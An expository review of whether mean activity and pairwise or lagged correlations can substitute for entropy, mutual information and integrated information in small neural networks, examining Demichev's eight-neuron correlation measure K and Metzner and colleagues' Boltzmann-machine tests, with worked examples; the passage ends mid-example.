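# Can mean activity and pairwise correlations stand in for costly information measures of neural networks?

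## What the measures are and why some are costly

An information measure of a neural network quantifies, usually in bits, how uncertain the network's state is, or how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about another. Neuroscientists use these measures to study how neurons represent a stimulus or influence each other. Some theorists of consciousness hold that one family of them, integrated information, measures experience itself. All of these measures depend on the probabilities of the network's joint states, which are the complete on-off patterns of its neurons. A network of N two-state neurons has 2^N such patterns, so each added neuron doubles the number.

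Mean activity and pairwise correlation are far easier to estimate than the information measures. Mean activity is one number per neuron and pairwise correlation is one number per pair of neurons, and an experimenter can estimate both from a fairly short recording. If they could stand in for the information measures, researchers could study networks for which those measures are now impractical to estimate.

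Demichev (2014) argues in *Effect of Activity and Inter-Cluster Correlations on Information-Theoretic Properties of Neural Networks* that information measures are important for quantifying a network's cognitive abilities, but that approximate methods for computing them are poorly developed, while good methods exist for averages of neural activity. Recovering a full probability distribution from a few of its averages is an old problem without a general solution, so Demichev looked for a numerical relationship between the averages and the information measures in small networks instead of deriving one.

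### Activity and correlation

Write v_i = 1 when neuron i is active and v_i = 0 when it is quiet. The state of the network is then a string such as 10110. Angle brackets stand for an average over the probabilities of all states. The mean activity of neuron i is ⟨v_i⟩, which for a variable that is only ever 0 or 1 is simply the probability that the neuron is active. The mean activity of the network is the average of these over all N neurons. (Demichev's printed formula lacks the division by N, but the paper's starting value of 1/2 shows that an average is meant.)

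Averages of products of activities are moments. The means ⟨v_i⟩ are first-order moments. The second-order moment ⟨v_i v_j⟩ is the probability that neurons i and j are active together. It can be large merely because both neurons are busy, so the covariance subtracts what two independent neurons would produce:

c_ij = ⟨v_i v_j⟩ − ⟨v_i⟩⟨v_j⟩

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

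r_ij = c_ij / (σ_i σ_j), with σ_i = √(⟨v_i⟩(1 − ⟨v_i⟩)) for on-off neurons

"Pairwise correlation" means this coefficient, with both activities taken at the same time step. Lagged correlation uses the same formula but pairs one neuron's activity at one time step with a neuron's activity at the next.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

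Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, describe it as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the variable's state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

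H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose two neurons are both active 40% of the time, both quiet 40% of the time, and each active alone 10% of the time. Each neuron has a mean activity of 0.5. The second-order moment is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the correlation is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Each neuron alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair has a joint entropy of 1.722 bits. The conditional entropy of one neuron given the other is therefore 0.722 bits, and the mutual information is 0.278 bits. Timme and Lapish use the same probabilities for a pair of linked coins. Their tutorial gives the joint and conditional entropies as 1.73 and 0.73 bits, which is slightly too high.

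In this example, the two means and one second-order moment determine all four state probabilities. The probability that both neurons are active is ⟨v₁v₂⟩, the probability that only the first is active is ⟨v₁⟩ − ⟨v₁v₂⟩, and the other two follow similarly. When both means are one half, the mutual information depends only on the correlation r and equals 1 − h((1 + r)/2), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Means and pairwise moments are no longer enough for three neurons, because eight state probabilities that sum to 1 have seven free values, and the three means and three pairwise moments fix only six. The gap grows very quickly as more neurons are added.

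Correlation also has a sign, which mutual information lacks. Correlations of −0.6 and 0.6 both give 0.278 bits. Timme and Lapish point out that mutual information therefore cannot be used to tell whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. They also built one artificial data set with a linear relationship and two with nonlinear ones. Mutual information was significant for all three, but the correlation coefficient was significant only for the linear one. Zero covariance between two on-off neurons means they are independent, but graded signals, or groups of three or more neurons, can be dependent even when every pairwise correlation is zero.

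### Integrated information: the whole against its parts

Mutual information can be large even in a system that is not unified. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a digital camera whose sensor has a million on-off photodiodes. The sensor can distinguish 2^1,000,000 images, but the photodiodes do not interact, and cutting the chip into single photodiodes would not change its performance. Integrated information is meant to measure only the information that such a cut would destroy.

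The calculation starts by treating every earlier state of the network as equally likely. The network's present state and wiring then narrow down which earlier states could have led to it, and the effective information is the resulting drop in uncertainty. In a network of three connected AND gates (units that fire only when all their inputs are active), the state 001 has one possible predecessor out of eight, which gives 3 bits, while the state 000 has four, which gives only 1 bit.

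The next step is to divide the network into parts and treat each part as a separate system, with random noise replacing the signals from the other parts. The past states consistent with the separate parts are then compared with those consistent with the whole. For example, a network of four neurons might consist of two unconnected pairs, with the neurons in each pair copying each other. The whole network yields 4 bits and each pair alone yields 2, so the whole adds nothing and its integrated information is zero.

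A different cut, one that splits both pairs, would have given 4 bits. The calculation therefore has to search for the cut that loses the least information, called the minimum information partition. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2019) calls it the system's "weakest link". Cutting a single neuron off from the rest tends to lose little just because one neuron cannot carry much information, so the search divides each loss by a term that reflects the size of the smaller part before comparing cuts. The reported value is the undivided loss for the chosen partition.

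Versions of the theory differ mainly in how they define the "difference" and the "partial system" to which the whole is compared, according to *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026). *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classified hundreds of possible combinations of these choices and found that only a handful had a minimum of attractive properties. Three versions matter most here.

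**Average Φ** is the oldest of the three and the closest to ordinary information theory. It averages over the network's states, and Demichev computes it from conditional entropies. For a cut of network V into parts M¹ and M², the loss is

H(M¹₀|M¹ₜ) + H(M²₀|M²ₜ) − H(V₀|Vₜ)

where the subscripts 0 and t mark the starting time and a later time. This is the uncertainty about the past that remains when each part is considered alone, minus the uncertainty that remains for the whole. The search covers only cuts into two parts, and the divisor is the entropy of whichever part has less.

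**Φ3.0** comes from version 3.0 of integrated information theory, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) published in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It has a separate value for each state of the network. For every subset of neurons, the calculation finds how the subset's present state constrains the past and next states of other subsets, and keeps the constraints that no partition of the subset can reproduce. Together, these constraints form the cause–effect structure. The calculation then cuts the connections running from one part of the network to another, rebuilds the structure and measures its distance from the original. Φ3.0 is the smallest such distance over all cuts, whereas average Φ is a difference between entropies.

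**φ**, as defined by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), determines whether a set of units counts as one whole. They distinguish it from capital Φ, which sums over all the components of the system's cause–effect structure. Calculating φ starts by selecting the next state that the present state most strongly specifies. If that state has probability p in the intact network and q after a cut, the loss is p log₂(p/q). A matching formula covers causes. The cuts are directional, and *System Integrated Information* (2023) explains that each may remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026), Mayner, Marshall and Tononi capped φ at −log₂ p, the surprise of the selected state, so a fully deterministic network now scores zero. Their reason is that a system with only one possible future has no alternatives to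 select from.

The three measures do not all track the same underlying quantity, as a two-neuron loop shows. Each neuron copies the other's previous state correctly with probability η. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) derives φ for the state with both neurons active as the smaller of 2η² log₂(2η) and −2 log₂ η. This is 0.658 "ibits", the theory's probability-weighted bits, at η = 0.75 and zero at η = 1. Demichev's formula for average Φ, applied to the same loop with all starting states equally likely, gives 2(1 − h(η)), which is 0.377 bits at η = 0.75 and 2 bits at η = 1. Raising η from 0.75 to 1 therefore increases average Φ to its maximum but reduces φ to zero.

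| Reliability η | Mean activity | Same-time correlation | Lagged correlation | Average Φ (bits) | φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Mean activity and same-time correlation are the same in both rows. Only the lagged correlation, here between one neuron now and the other a step later, changes with reliability. Any claim that an easily computed statistic tracks "integrated information" has to specify which version of that measure and which kind of correlation.

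Much of the interest in these quantities comes from what the theory's proponents believe about them. Balduzzi and Tononi present consciousness as integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues identify an experience with a cause–effect structure and its quantity with capital Φ. Many researchers reject this identification. Some object that it implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists nearly everywhere in matter. Others accept much of the approach but doubt the mathematics. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for a brain. Its formulas require that the next state depend only on the present one, but brain activity, as researchers usually model it, also depends on its earlier history.

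### What the calculation costs

The number of means and pairwise correlations grows roughly with the square of the network's size, while the number of states and the number of ways to cut the network in two grow exponentially.

| Neurons | Means | Pairs | Joint states | Two-way partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 256 | 127 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 |
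| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

A hundred neurons thus have 5,050 first- and second-order moments but 2^100 possible states. Lagged correlations add N² more numbers, or 10,000 in this case, which a computer can still handle easily.

The number of joint states makes the measures hard to compute even before any search over partitions. To obtain the conditional entropy for eight neurons, Demichev had to solve a system of 256 differential equations from each of 256 starting states. With recorded neurons, the problem is too little data. Timme and Lapish know of no agreed standard for how much is enough, but report an informal view among researchers that more than ten observations per possible joint state is ideal. At one observation per millisecond, collecting ten per state would take under three hours for 20 neurons and about 4 × 10²⁰ years for 100. Conditional entropy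 across time is even harder to estimate because it requires the probabilities of pairs of earlier and later states, and eight neurons already have 65,536 such pairs.

Integrated information also requires a transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. In a simulation, the programmer can put the network into each state and observe what follows. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016) calls a complete matrix nearly impossible to estimate in an actual neural system, since some states may never occur during a reasonable period of observation. Barrett and Seth (2011) had already addressed this problem in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* by designing new measures for recorded signals. For Gaussian signals, formulas that use covariances can replace the matrix.

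Φ3.0 is the most expensive of the three versions to have a published cost estimate. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *PyPhi*, the paper introducing the standard software for the theory, put the growth in computing time at n × 53^n for n units. Three nested searches account for much of this, as *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023) lays out:

- The program must consider every directed two-way cut of the system, plus the uncut system. Eight neurons have 255 of these.
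- For each cut it must examine every non-empty subset of neurons, again 255.
- For each subset it must compare probability distributions over every possible target set and every split of that set, about 2 × 3^n comparisons, or 13,122.

For eight neurons, the product is about 850 million comparisons for one state of one candidate system. The software usually makes each comparison with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another. In general, the computation needed to find this distance also grows exponentially.

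Mayner and colleagues timed the calculation on 32 processor cores, for rings of noisy majority gates (units that tend to follow most of their inputs). Three units took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. The increase from five to seven units is roughly 600-fold, less than the 3,900-fold that the formula would give, and they caution that actual times vary a lot with the network's structure. They place the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. Faster computers help little, because at the formula's rate of growth, a machine 50 times as fast could not handle even one more unit in the same time.

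### What a substitute would have to do

A simple statistic, such as mean activity, can stand in for an information measure in several senses. The strictest is value matching, where the statistic equals the information measure or converts into it by a fixed formula. A weaker standard is ranking, where the statistic puts a set of networks in the right order without giving the right values. Co-movement is weaker still in practice, and means that the two rise and fall together as someone changes one network's noise or connection strength.

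Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, used different statistics for the first two of these. For shortcuts within the Φ3.0 calculation, they used Pearson correlation and linear regression because they expected the values to match closely. For looser stand-ins, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order. A perfect Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee that values match, because a measure that is always double the true value also has a correlation of 1, so the slope and intercept of the regression matter too.

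A statistic that matches a measure's values also meets the other two standards. Ranking every network correctly at every setting would guarantee co-movement, but no study tests every network at every setting. A statistic can rank a batch of networks well at one noise level and still move the wrong way when the noise changes in any one of them. In the two-neuron loop, co-movement fails badly even between two measures that share a name. Barrett and colleagues report that, in simple model systems, practical measures of integrated information often moved in different directions in response to the same parameter change.

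They also distinguish a proxy from an approximation. A approximates B only if both are well defined and the largest discrepancy between them can be bounded. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates a rocket's path in this sense, because physicists can calculate how far its prediction may deviate from that of general relativity. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living. It is informative, but no formula connects the two, even in theory. The same number can approximate one quantity and be a proxy for another. For example, transfer entropy measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal. An estimate of it from two scalp recordings approximates the value that unlimited data would give, but it is only a proxy for the flow of information between the brain regions underneath.

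The theory's own software includes two shortcuts for Φ3.0 that Mayner and colleagues call approximations, but only the first is one by this test. "Cut one" tries only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. It can miss the cut that makes the least difference, so it can overestimate Φ3.0 but never underestimates it. Since Φ3.0 is never negative, the error is at most the reported value, which is a loose bound. "No new concepts" skips any constraints that first appear after a cut. It is often accurate, but Mayner and colleagues state that it provides no bound in either direction, so it is a proxy.

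In networks of three or more neurons, mean activity and pairwise correlation are by default only proxies for all the measures above. Entropy is the most promising candidate for something better than a proxy, because the maximum-entropy model, the most random distribution that matches the measured means and correlations, gives an upper bound on the true entropy. Average Φ is harder to bound this way because it subtracts one conditional entropy from others, and upper bounds on each term do not give an upper bound on the difference.

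## Eight-neuron chains: activity and correlation against integrated information

Demichev compared activity and correlation with integrated information in networks of eight neurons, which are small enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly. The results therefore have no sampling error, though they may depend a good deal on the choice of model and networks.

### The model and the networks

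Each neuron in this model is either active or quiescent. An active neuron becomes quiescent at a constant decay rate α. A quiescent neuron turns on at a rate f multiplied by the number of its active inputs. Demichev calls this proportionality a linear activation function. If time is measured in units of 1/f, the only free parameter is the ratio λ = α/f. At λ = 0.1, a single active input turns a neuron on at ten times the decay rate, and at λ = 1 the two rates are equal.

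The two-state neuron goes back to Cowan's *Stochastic Neurodynamics*, which treats it as the simple case of a neuron with a third, refractory state. Cowan considered the full equations difficult to solve and said that in practice people use only the first few moments.

The same rules describe an infection that passes between neighbours and leaves no immunity. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that the infection-free state in such models is absorbing, meaning that the system cannot leave it. Neurons in Demichev's model fire only when they have an active input, so a finite network eventually stops firing permanently, and its state then holds no information about how it started. All the measures therefore depend on when they are taken, and Demichev took them after one unit of time.

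Demichev used six undirected networks, in which every connection works both ways, and six directed ones. Each was a chain of eight neurons, and most had some shortcuts added. The undirected networks ran at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.2 and the directed ones at λ = 0.1 and 0.3, giving 36 combinations of network and λ.

At the start, all 256 activity patterns were equally likely, so the mean activity was 1/2 and the average second-order moment was 1/4. Demichev's exact solutions from each starting pattern give the probability of every later pattern, and these probabilities determine all the entropies, means and covariances.

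A uniform start also makes conditional entropy easy to interpret. The starting pattern has 8 bits of entropy. If its conditional entropy given the later pattern is 0, the later pattern determines the start completely, and if it is 8 bits, the later pattern gives no information about the start. Average Φ is then the information about the start retained by the whole network, minus the information its two parts retain separately.

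### Activity and the memory of the starting state

At each fixed λ, conditional entropy increased roughly linearly with mean activity across networks of both types. It also increased roughly linearly with the average second-order moment, but it was more sensitive to mean activity.

When Demichev kept the network fixed and varied λ, the relationship reversed, with a lower λ giving higher activity and lower conditional entropy. Comparing the activity of two networks therefore cannot show which has lost more information, unless both have the same λ.

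An isolated neuron that can only decay shows why the reversal occurs. (This example is not Demichev's.) If the neuron starts active with probability 1/2, its activity after one time unit is 0.5e^(−λ). A neuron that is still active then must have started active, but a quiet one may have started quiet or decayed. The chance that a quiet neuron decayed is 9% at λ = 0.1 and 39% at λ = 1. Faster decay therefore lowers activity and also makes the neuron's later state less informative about its starting state.

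If a steady input switches the neuron on at a rate of 1 whenever it is quiet, activity rises. But the input also overwrites the neuron's memory of its starting state, because an active neuron may now have started active or quiet.

| Decay rate λ | Input rate | Activity after one time unit | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
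| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Adding input raises both the activity and the entropy at either decay rate, while adding decay lowers the activity and raises the entropy at either input rate. In Demichev's networks, a shortcut acts like extra input, and a higher λ is extra decay.

The same reasoning works for a whole network in its first moments. Let d be the average number of inputs per neuron. Half of the neurons are quiescent at the start and half of their inputs are active, so neurons switch on at an average rate of d/4 each and switch off at an average rate of λ/2. This gives

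early change in mean activity = d/4 − λ/2

early rate of state changes = d/4 + λ/2

Every change of state destroys some information about the starting pattern, so the conditional entropy at first grows with the sum, while the activity follows the difference. These formulas can't predict Demichev's values because one full time unit is too long for them, but they give the right signs.

At a fixed λ, early mean activity depends only on d, the number of connections per neuron. Mean activity may therefore have ordered the networks by conditional entropy largely because it reflects their number of shortcuts, which can be counted directly from the wiring diagram. A better test would compare networks with equal numbers of connections in different arrangements.

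The reversal within a single network depends on which rate the experimenter changes. Because Demichev measured time in units of 1/f, changing λ means changing the decay rate while connection strength stays fixed. Strengthening the connections instead, with the decay rate and clock time fixed, would at first raise both activity and conditional entropy.

The result can change again at later times. Cassandro, Galves and Löcherbach (2017), in *Information transmission and criticality in the contact process*, studied the same rules on an infinite chain, with the decay rate fixed at 1. They started two distant neurons at one of two activity levels and asked how well the later state of a neuron midway between them would distinguish those levels. They proved that stronger activation improves this discrimination even beyond the critical point, above which activity can last forever, and worsens it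 only when activation is much stronger still. Stronger activation destroys local memory early on, but it also carries information about the starting state to neurons that would otherwise never receive it.

Pairwise correlation did worse than activity. The average Pearson coefficient was almost the same in all six undirected networks, so it could not distinguish them. Demichev dropped covariance because the relationship between conditional entropy and average covariance changed with λ.

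In discussing the flat Pearson coefficient, Demichev cites *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011). Pernice and colleagues showed that in networks whose neurons all have similar numbers of connections, the average correlation depends on the average connectivity and not on the exact wiring, though the details matter in networks with hubs or dense patches. This does not quite explain Demichev's finding, because their "correlation" is a covariance of spike counts, whereas Demichev's flat quantity is the normalised coefficient. A bare chain and a chain with shortcuts also differ in average connectivity. The finding fits better with their point that wiring affects the variances as well as the covariances, so normalising the covariances by the variances can hide the wiring's effect. They warn that the coefficient can miss even global synchrony.

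### A stand-in for average Φ

Demichev wanted a formula for average Φ that reflected both the network's memory and the connection between its parts. Low conditional entropy means good memory, and at a fixed λ low conditional entropy goes with low activity, so the formula should contain 1/v, where v is the mean activity. For the connection between parts, Demichev introduced an inter-cluster correlation coefficient. For a division of the network into parts S and S′ it is

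k(S,S′) = 2c(S,S′) / (c(S) + c(S′))

Here c(S,S′) is the average covariance over pairs with one neuron in each part, and c(S) and c(S′) are the average covariances over pairs inside S and inside S′. The coefficient measures the typical covariance across the cut relative to the typical covariance within the parts. Written without arguments, k is the smallest value of the coefficient over all divisions. Both k and average Φ are zero if the network consists of two disconnected pieces.

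In a bare chain of eight neurons where only neighbours covary, all by the same amount c, a cut through the middle separates 16 pairs of neurons. Only one of these is a neighbouring pair, so the average covariance across the cut is c/16. Each half contains six pairs, three of them neighbours, so the average covariance within each half is c/2. The coefficient is therefore 2(c/16)/(c/2 + c/2) = 1/8, the lowest value for any division of the chain. Shortcuts across the middle would raise the coefficient.

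Finding k still requires a search over divisions. The formula is undefined when one part is a single neuron, because a single neuron contains no pairs, but this excludes only 8 of the 127 two-way divisions of eight neurons. Scoring each division takes little computation, because it needs only averages of known covariances rather than the 2^N state probabilities. However, the number of divisions doubles with each added neuron, as it does for average Φ.

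The stand-in combines the two ingredients:

K = (1/v) · 1/(δ + 1/k)

Demichev calls K the correlation capacity for information integration. The parameter δ is chosen to suit the data, not derived from theory. Writing the second factor as k/(1 + δk) shows how δ limits the effect of correlation. When δk is small, K is close to k/v, so it rises almost in proportion to correlation. As δk becomes large, K approaches 1/(δv) and hardly changes with correlation. The last column of the table gives the increase in K when k rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, at constant activity.

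| Networks | λ | Chosen δ | Increase in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 0.1 | 15 | 25% |
| Undirected | 0.3 | 15 | 25% |
| Undirected | 1.0 | 4 | 80% |
| Undirected | 1.2 | 2 | 133% |
| Directed | 0.1 | 12 | 31% |
| Directed | 0.3 | 12 | 31% |

With these values, average Φ rose with K in each of the six groups, and Demichev describes the relationship as close to linear.

### How much the fit proves

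Each of those near-linear plots has six points, one per network. The line's slope, its intercept and δ are all adjustable, and with that much freedom six points can lie close to a line even if the formula is only roughly right. Demichev gives no correlation coefficient or error for the fit and tests K only on the networks used to choose δ. The best evidence for K is that a single δ worked for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 in the undirected networks, and again in the directed ones. If the close fit came only from the adjustable numbers, one would expect δ to vary more than that. It does vary at higher λ, where it falls from 15 to 4 and then to 2.

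A more serious problem appears when λ varies. Demichev also plotted average Φ against mean activity for each undirected network at different values of λ, and found that average Φ rises steadily with activity. But K contains 1/v, which falls as activity rises, so K falls as average Φ rises unless k compensates.

The changing δ makes this worse. With k at 1/8, as in the idealised chain, the second factor of K is 1/23 at λ = 0.1 and 1/10 at λ = 1.2. The factor 1/v is also larger at λ = 1.2, because activity is lower there. K is therefore more than twice as large at λ = 1.2, although average Φ is larger at λ = 0.1. If k is 1/8 at λ = 0.1, K can order the two settings correctly only if k at λ = 1.2 is below 1/21. The problem arises because Demichev took the factor 1/v from a comparison of networks at one λ, and the relationship reverses sign when λ changes.

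K might then rank networks that share a λ, but its values are not directly comparable across different λ. This limits its use on recorded neurons, because experimenters seldom know the neurons' decay rates and connection strengths, which may also change between recordings.

Average Φ rose steadily, although Demichev had expected it to peak near the phase transition, where a network is neither very active nor very quiet. Balduzzi and Tononi had reported such a peak in four small networks of neurons that fire when they receive two or more spikes. Integrated information was highest when an intermediate number of neurons were firing, and low when all or none were. Both findings can be right, because Balduzzi and Tononi compared different states of one network under fixed rules, while Demichev averaged over all states and changed the rules.

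### What K leaves out

K uses only activities measured at the same moment, whereas average Φ concerns the relation between an earlier and a later state. In Demichev's networks the two are linked, because every covariance at the end of the time unit arose from interactions during it. Other networks lack that link. In *Integrated Information in the Spiking-Bursting Stochastic Model*, Kanakov, Gordleeva and Zaikin (2019) analysed a model of neurons influenced by astrocytes, a type of support cell. A hidden switch occasionally makes all the neurons fire together in a burst, and between bursts they fire at random, regardless of their earlier activity.

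The model is simple enough for Kanakov and colleagues to derive an exact formula for a close relative of average Φ, namely the information that the whole network's state carries about its later state, minus the information that each part carries about its own later state. The formula contains the probability of a burst, the probability that all the neurons in a part fire together without a burst, and a number ε for how well a burst now predicts a burst later. Same-time probabilities do not depend on ε, so ε can vary while every mean activity, every same-time covariance, and therefore K stay fixed. The network's state carries no information about its later state when ε is 0, but it does when ε is positive, and the integrated information is then positive too if all the neurons fire together by chance often enough. No formula built from same-time statistics could track that change, so a researcher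 would also need lagged correlations.

Demichev's model also has only excitatory connections, which keeps covariances from becoming negative. Neurons that inhibit each other can have negative covariances. At δ = 15, the denominator in the formula for K, δ + 1/k, is zero when k = −1/15, so a weak negative correlation between two parts could make K diverge.

Average Φ can also jump, whereas K cannot. The cut is selected by its divided loss, but the value reported is the undivided loss, so a small change in the network can change the value abruptly by changing which cut is selected. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied such jumps in φ, the measure from version 4.0 of the theory, which also uses one quantity for selection and another for the reported value. Scanning outwards from 400 random networks, they found 849 jumps, of which 99% changed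 φ by between 25% and 100%. They did not test average Φ, but *Measuring Integrated Information* mentions that normalising factors of the kind it uses are known to cause instability when parameters change smoothly. Demichev noticed that the selected cut changes as a network evolves, and thought the observation new. K is smooth because k is both minimised and reported, so it can match average Φ only between the jumps. K may also reach its minimum at a different division from the one selected for average Φ.

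Later simulations give another reason to doubt that one correlation-based formula will work everywhere. Average Φ can be calculated as information lost through the cut or as uncertainty gained. The two calculations agree with a uniform start, but they become separate measures when a network is observed in its own spontaneous activity. *Measuring Integrated Information* applied both to simulated random networks of eight nodes with continuous Gaussian signals. As average correlation rose, the information-loss measure tended to fall and the uncertainty measure tended to rise, with a modest hump in the middle. The two differ by exactly the mutual information between the parts at a single moment, which is itself a form of correlation. The comparison with K is indirect, because k is a ratio of covariances and not an average correlation, but anyone applying K to recordings would still have to decide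 first which measure it is meant to replace.

### Extending the result to large networks

Demichev's main argument for K is that its ingredients are moments, for which good approximate methods exist in large networks. In this model the moments are less convenient than they sound. The equation for one neuron's activity is

d⟨v_i⟩/dt = −λ⟨v_i⟩ + Σ_j w_ij(⟨v_j⟩ − ⟨v_i v_j⟩)

where w_ij is 1 if neuron j feeds neuron i and 0 otherwise. The last term is a second-order moment. Its own equation contains third-order moments, and so on up to the size of the network. *Systematic fluctuation expansion for neural network activity equations* (2009) describes this hierarchy for a similar class of models and points out that cutting it off requires some justification.

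The simplest cut-off treats every higher moment as a product of mean activities. This is good enough for estimating v but useless for K, because it sets every covariance to zero and makes k zero divided by zero. A usable cut-off has to keep at least the second-order moments and approximate the third-order ones. Alternatively, a researcher can estimate v and the covariances without a cut-off by simulating the network many times and averaging the results. Neither method shortens the search for the division with the smallest coefficient.

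Demichev hoped to extend the results to certain classes of large networks, starting with one that has a base layer of regular short-range links, as in a lattice or a fractal, and a second layer of long-range shortcuts. Demichev regarded this as a prototype of a cognitive network because studies of connections in the human brain had found a similar hierarchy. The small-network results were also meant to be useful in themselves, for example in designing robots with brain-like controllers. No one, including Demichev, seems to have tested K since, although Nilsen and colleagues later compared other easily computed measures with exact values in a far larger set of small networks.

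## Boltzmann machines: correlation in place of mutual information

Demichev's K contained only same-time statistics. In *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks*, Metzner, Yamakou and colleagues (2023) asked whether an average of lagged correlations, which compare successive moments, could replace the mutual information between a network's present state and its next one. This mutual information is simpler than integrated information, but it too becomes impractical to compute in large networks.

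### The network and the two measures

Their test system was a Boltzmann machine, a network of two-state neurons whose responses are partly random. A neuron's output s is +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. At each time step, neuron i adds up the weighted outputs of the neurons that feed it:

u_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

Neuron i is then on at the next step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u_i)). All the neurons update at once. A positive weight makes the receiving neuron tend to match the sender, and a negative weight makes it tend to do the opposite. If every weight is zero, each neuron is on with probability 1/2 at every step, independently of the others.

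These rules treat on and off symmetrically, so in the long run every neuron is on half the time, whatever the weights. Mean activity therefore cannot distinguish between these networks.

The information measure is

I = H(next state) − H(next state | present state)

which Metzner and colleagues call the information flux. It is high only if the network visits many states and each state is a good guide to its successor. The maximum for N neurons is N bits. Calculating it requires the probability of every pair of successive states, of which there are 1,024 for five neurons and 2^200 for a hundred.

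The proposed replacement is the root-mean-square (RMS) lagged correlation,

C = √( (1/N²) Σ_ij r_ij² )

where r_ij is the correlation between neuron i now and neuron j one step later. The sum includes each neuron's correlation with its own next value, which gives 25 coefficients for five neurons and 10,000 for a hundred.

Metzner and colleagues compared I and C using a sign-of-change score. They computed both measures for a series of networks and took the fraction of steps from one network to the next on which I and C moved in the same direction. The score is 1 if I and C always rise and fall together, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and below 0.5 if they move in opposite directions more often than not. When successive networks have unrelated random weights, the score tests only whether C ranks networks in the same order as I.

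### One neuron

The simplest case is a single neuron connected to itself with weight w. It repeats its state with probability κ = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its lagged correlation is 2κ − 1, and the mutual information between successive states is 1 − h(κ), where h is again the entropy of a two-way choice.

| Weight w | Repeat probability κ | Lagged correlation | RMS correlation | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
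| −4.6 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| −2.2 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.531 |
| −1.1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.189 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.189 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.531 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.919 |

Mutual information does not depend on the sign of the correlation. In a network where half the connections copy and half invert, positive and negative coefficients would cancel in a plain average, which could be zero even when the mutual information is high. Averaging the squares or absolute values of the coefficients prevents this. For one neuron, the information can be calculated exactly from the RMS correlation.

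Something close to this holds for larger networks as long as the weights are weak. Each connection then contributes about r²/(2 ln 2) bits, which is the formula above for small r, and the contributions roughly add up. With N² possible connections, the total is

I ≈ N²C² / (2 ln 2)

For a fixed number of neurons, information therefore rises with C. This is a reason to expect correlation to work in place of mutual information in weakly connected networks, but the argument does not cover strongly connected ones.

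### Random five-neuron networks

For each of three ranges of weights, Metzner and colleagues generated 100 series of 100 random weight matrices for networks of five neurons and simulated each network for 10,000 steps. The sign-of-change score was about 0.75 for weights within ±0.1, higher for weights within ±1, and below 0.5 for weights within ±10. They concluded that information is approximately an increasing function of RMS correlation in networks with moderately strong connections.

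Sampling noise can explain why the score was lower at ±0.1 than at ±1, even though the weak-weight formula should be most accurate at ±0.1. If the weights are spread evenly over ±0.1, the formula gives an average of only 0.015 bits, and a typical network differs from that average by about 0.003 bits. An estimate from 10,000 steps divides its counts among 1,024 possible transitions, which adds roughly 0.07 bits of spurious information and a random error of about 0.004 bits. With errors of that size, the expected score is only about three quarters even if the underlying relationship is perfect. Networks with weights up to ±1 carry roughly 1 bit, so the same errors hardly affect their order.

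The failure at ±10 is a different matter, because there the information is often large and the relationship itself breaks down.

### Why strong connections break the match

A neuron with a single input of weight 10 fails to copy that input about once in 22,000 steps. Networks with strong connections are therefore nearly deterministic and tend to repeat a cycle of states. Each state in the cycle determines the next, so the mutual information for a cycle of M states is log₂ M bits. It depends only on the cycle's length, whereas C depends on how similarly the neurons behave during the cycle.

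Three deterministic networks of three neurons, constructed as examples and not taken from the study, illustrate the difference. In the first, the neurons alternate at every step between all on and all off. This network has two states and carries 1 bit, but every lagged correlation is −1, so C is 1.

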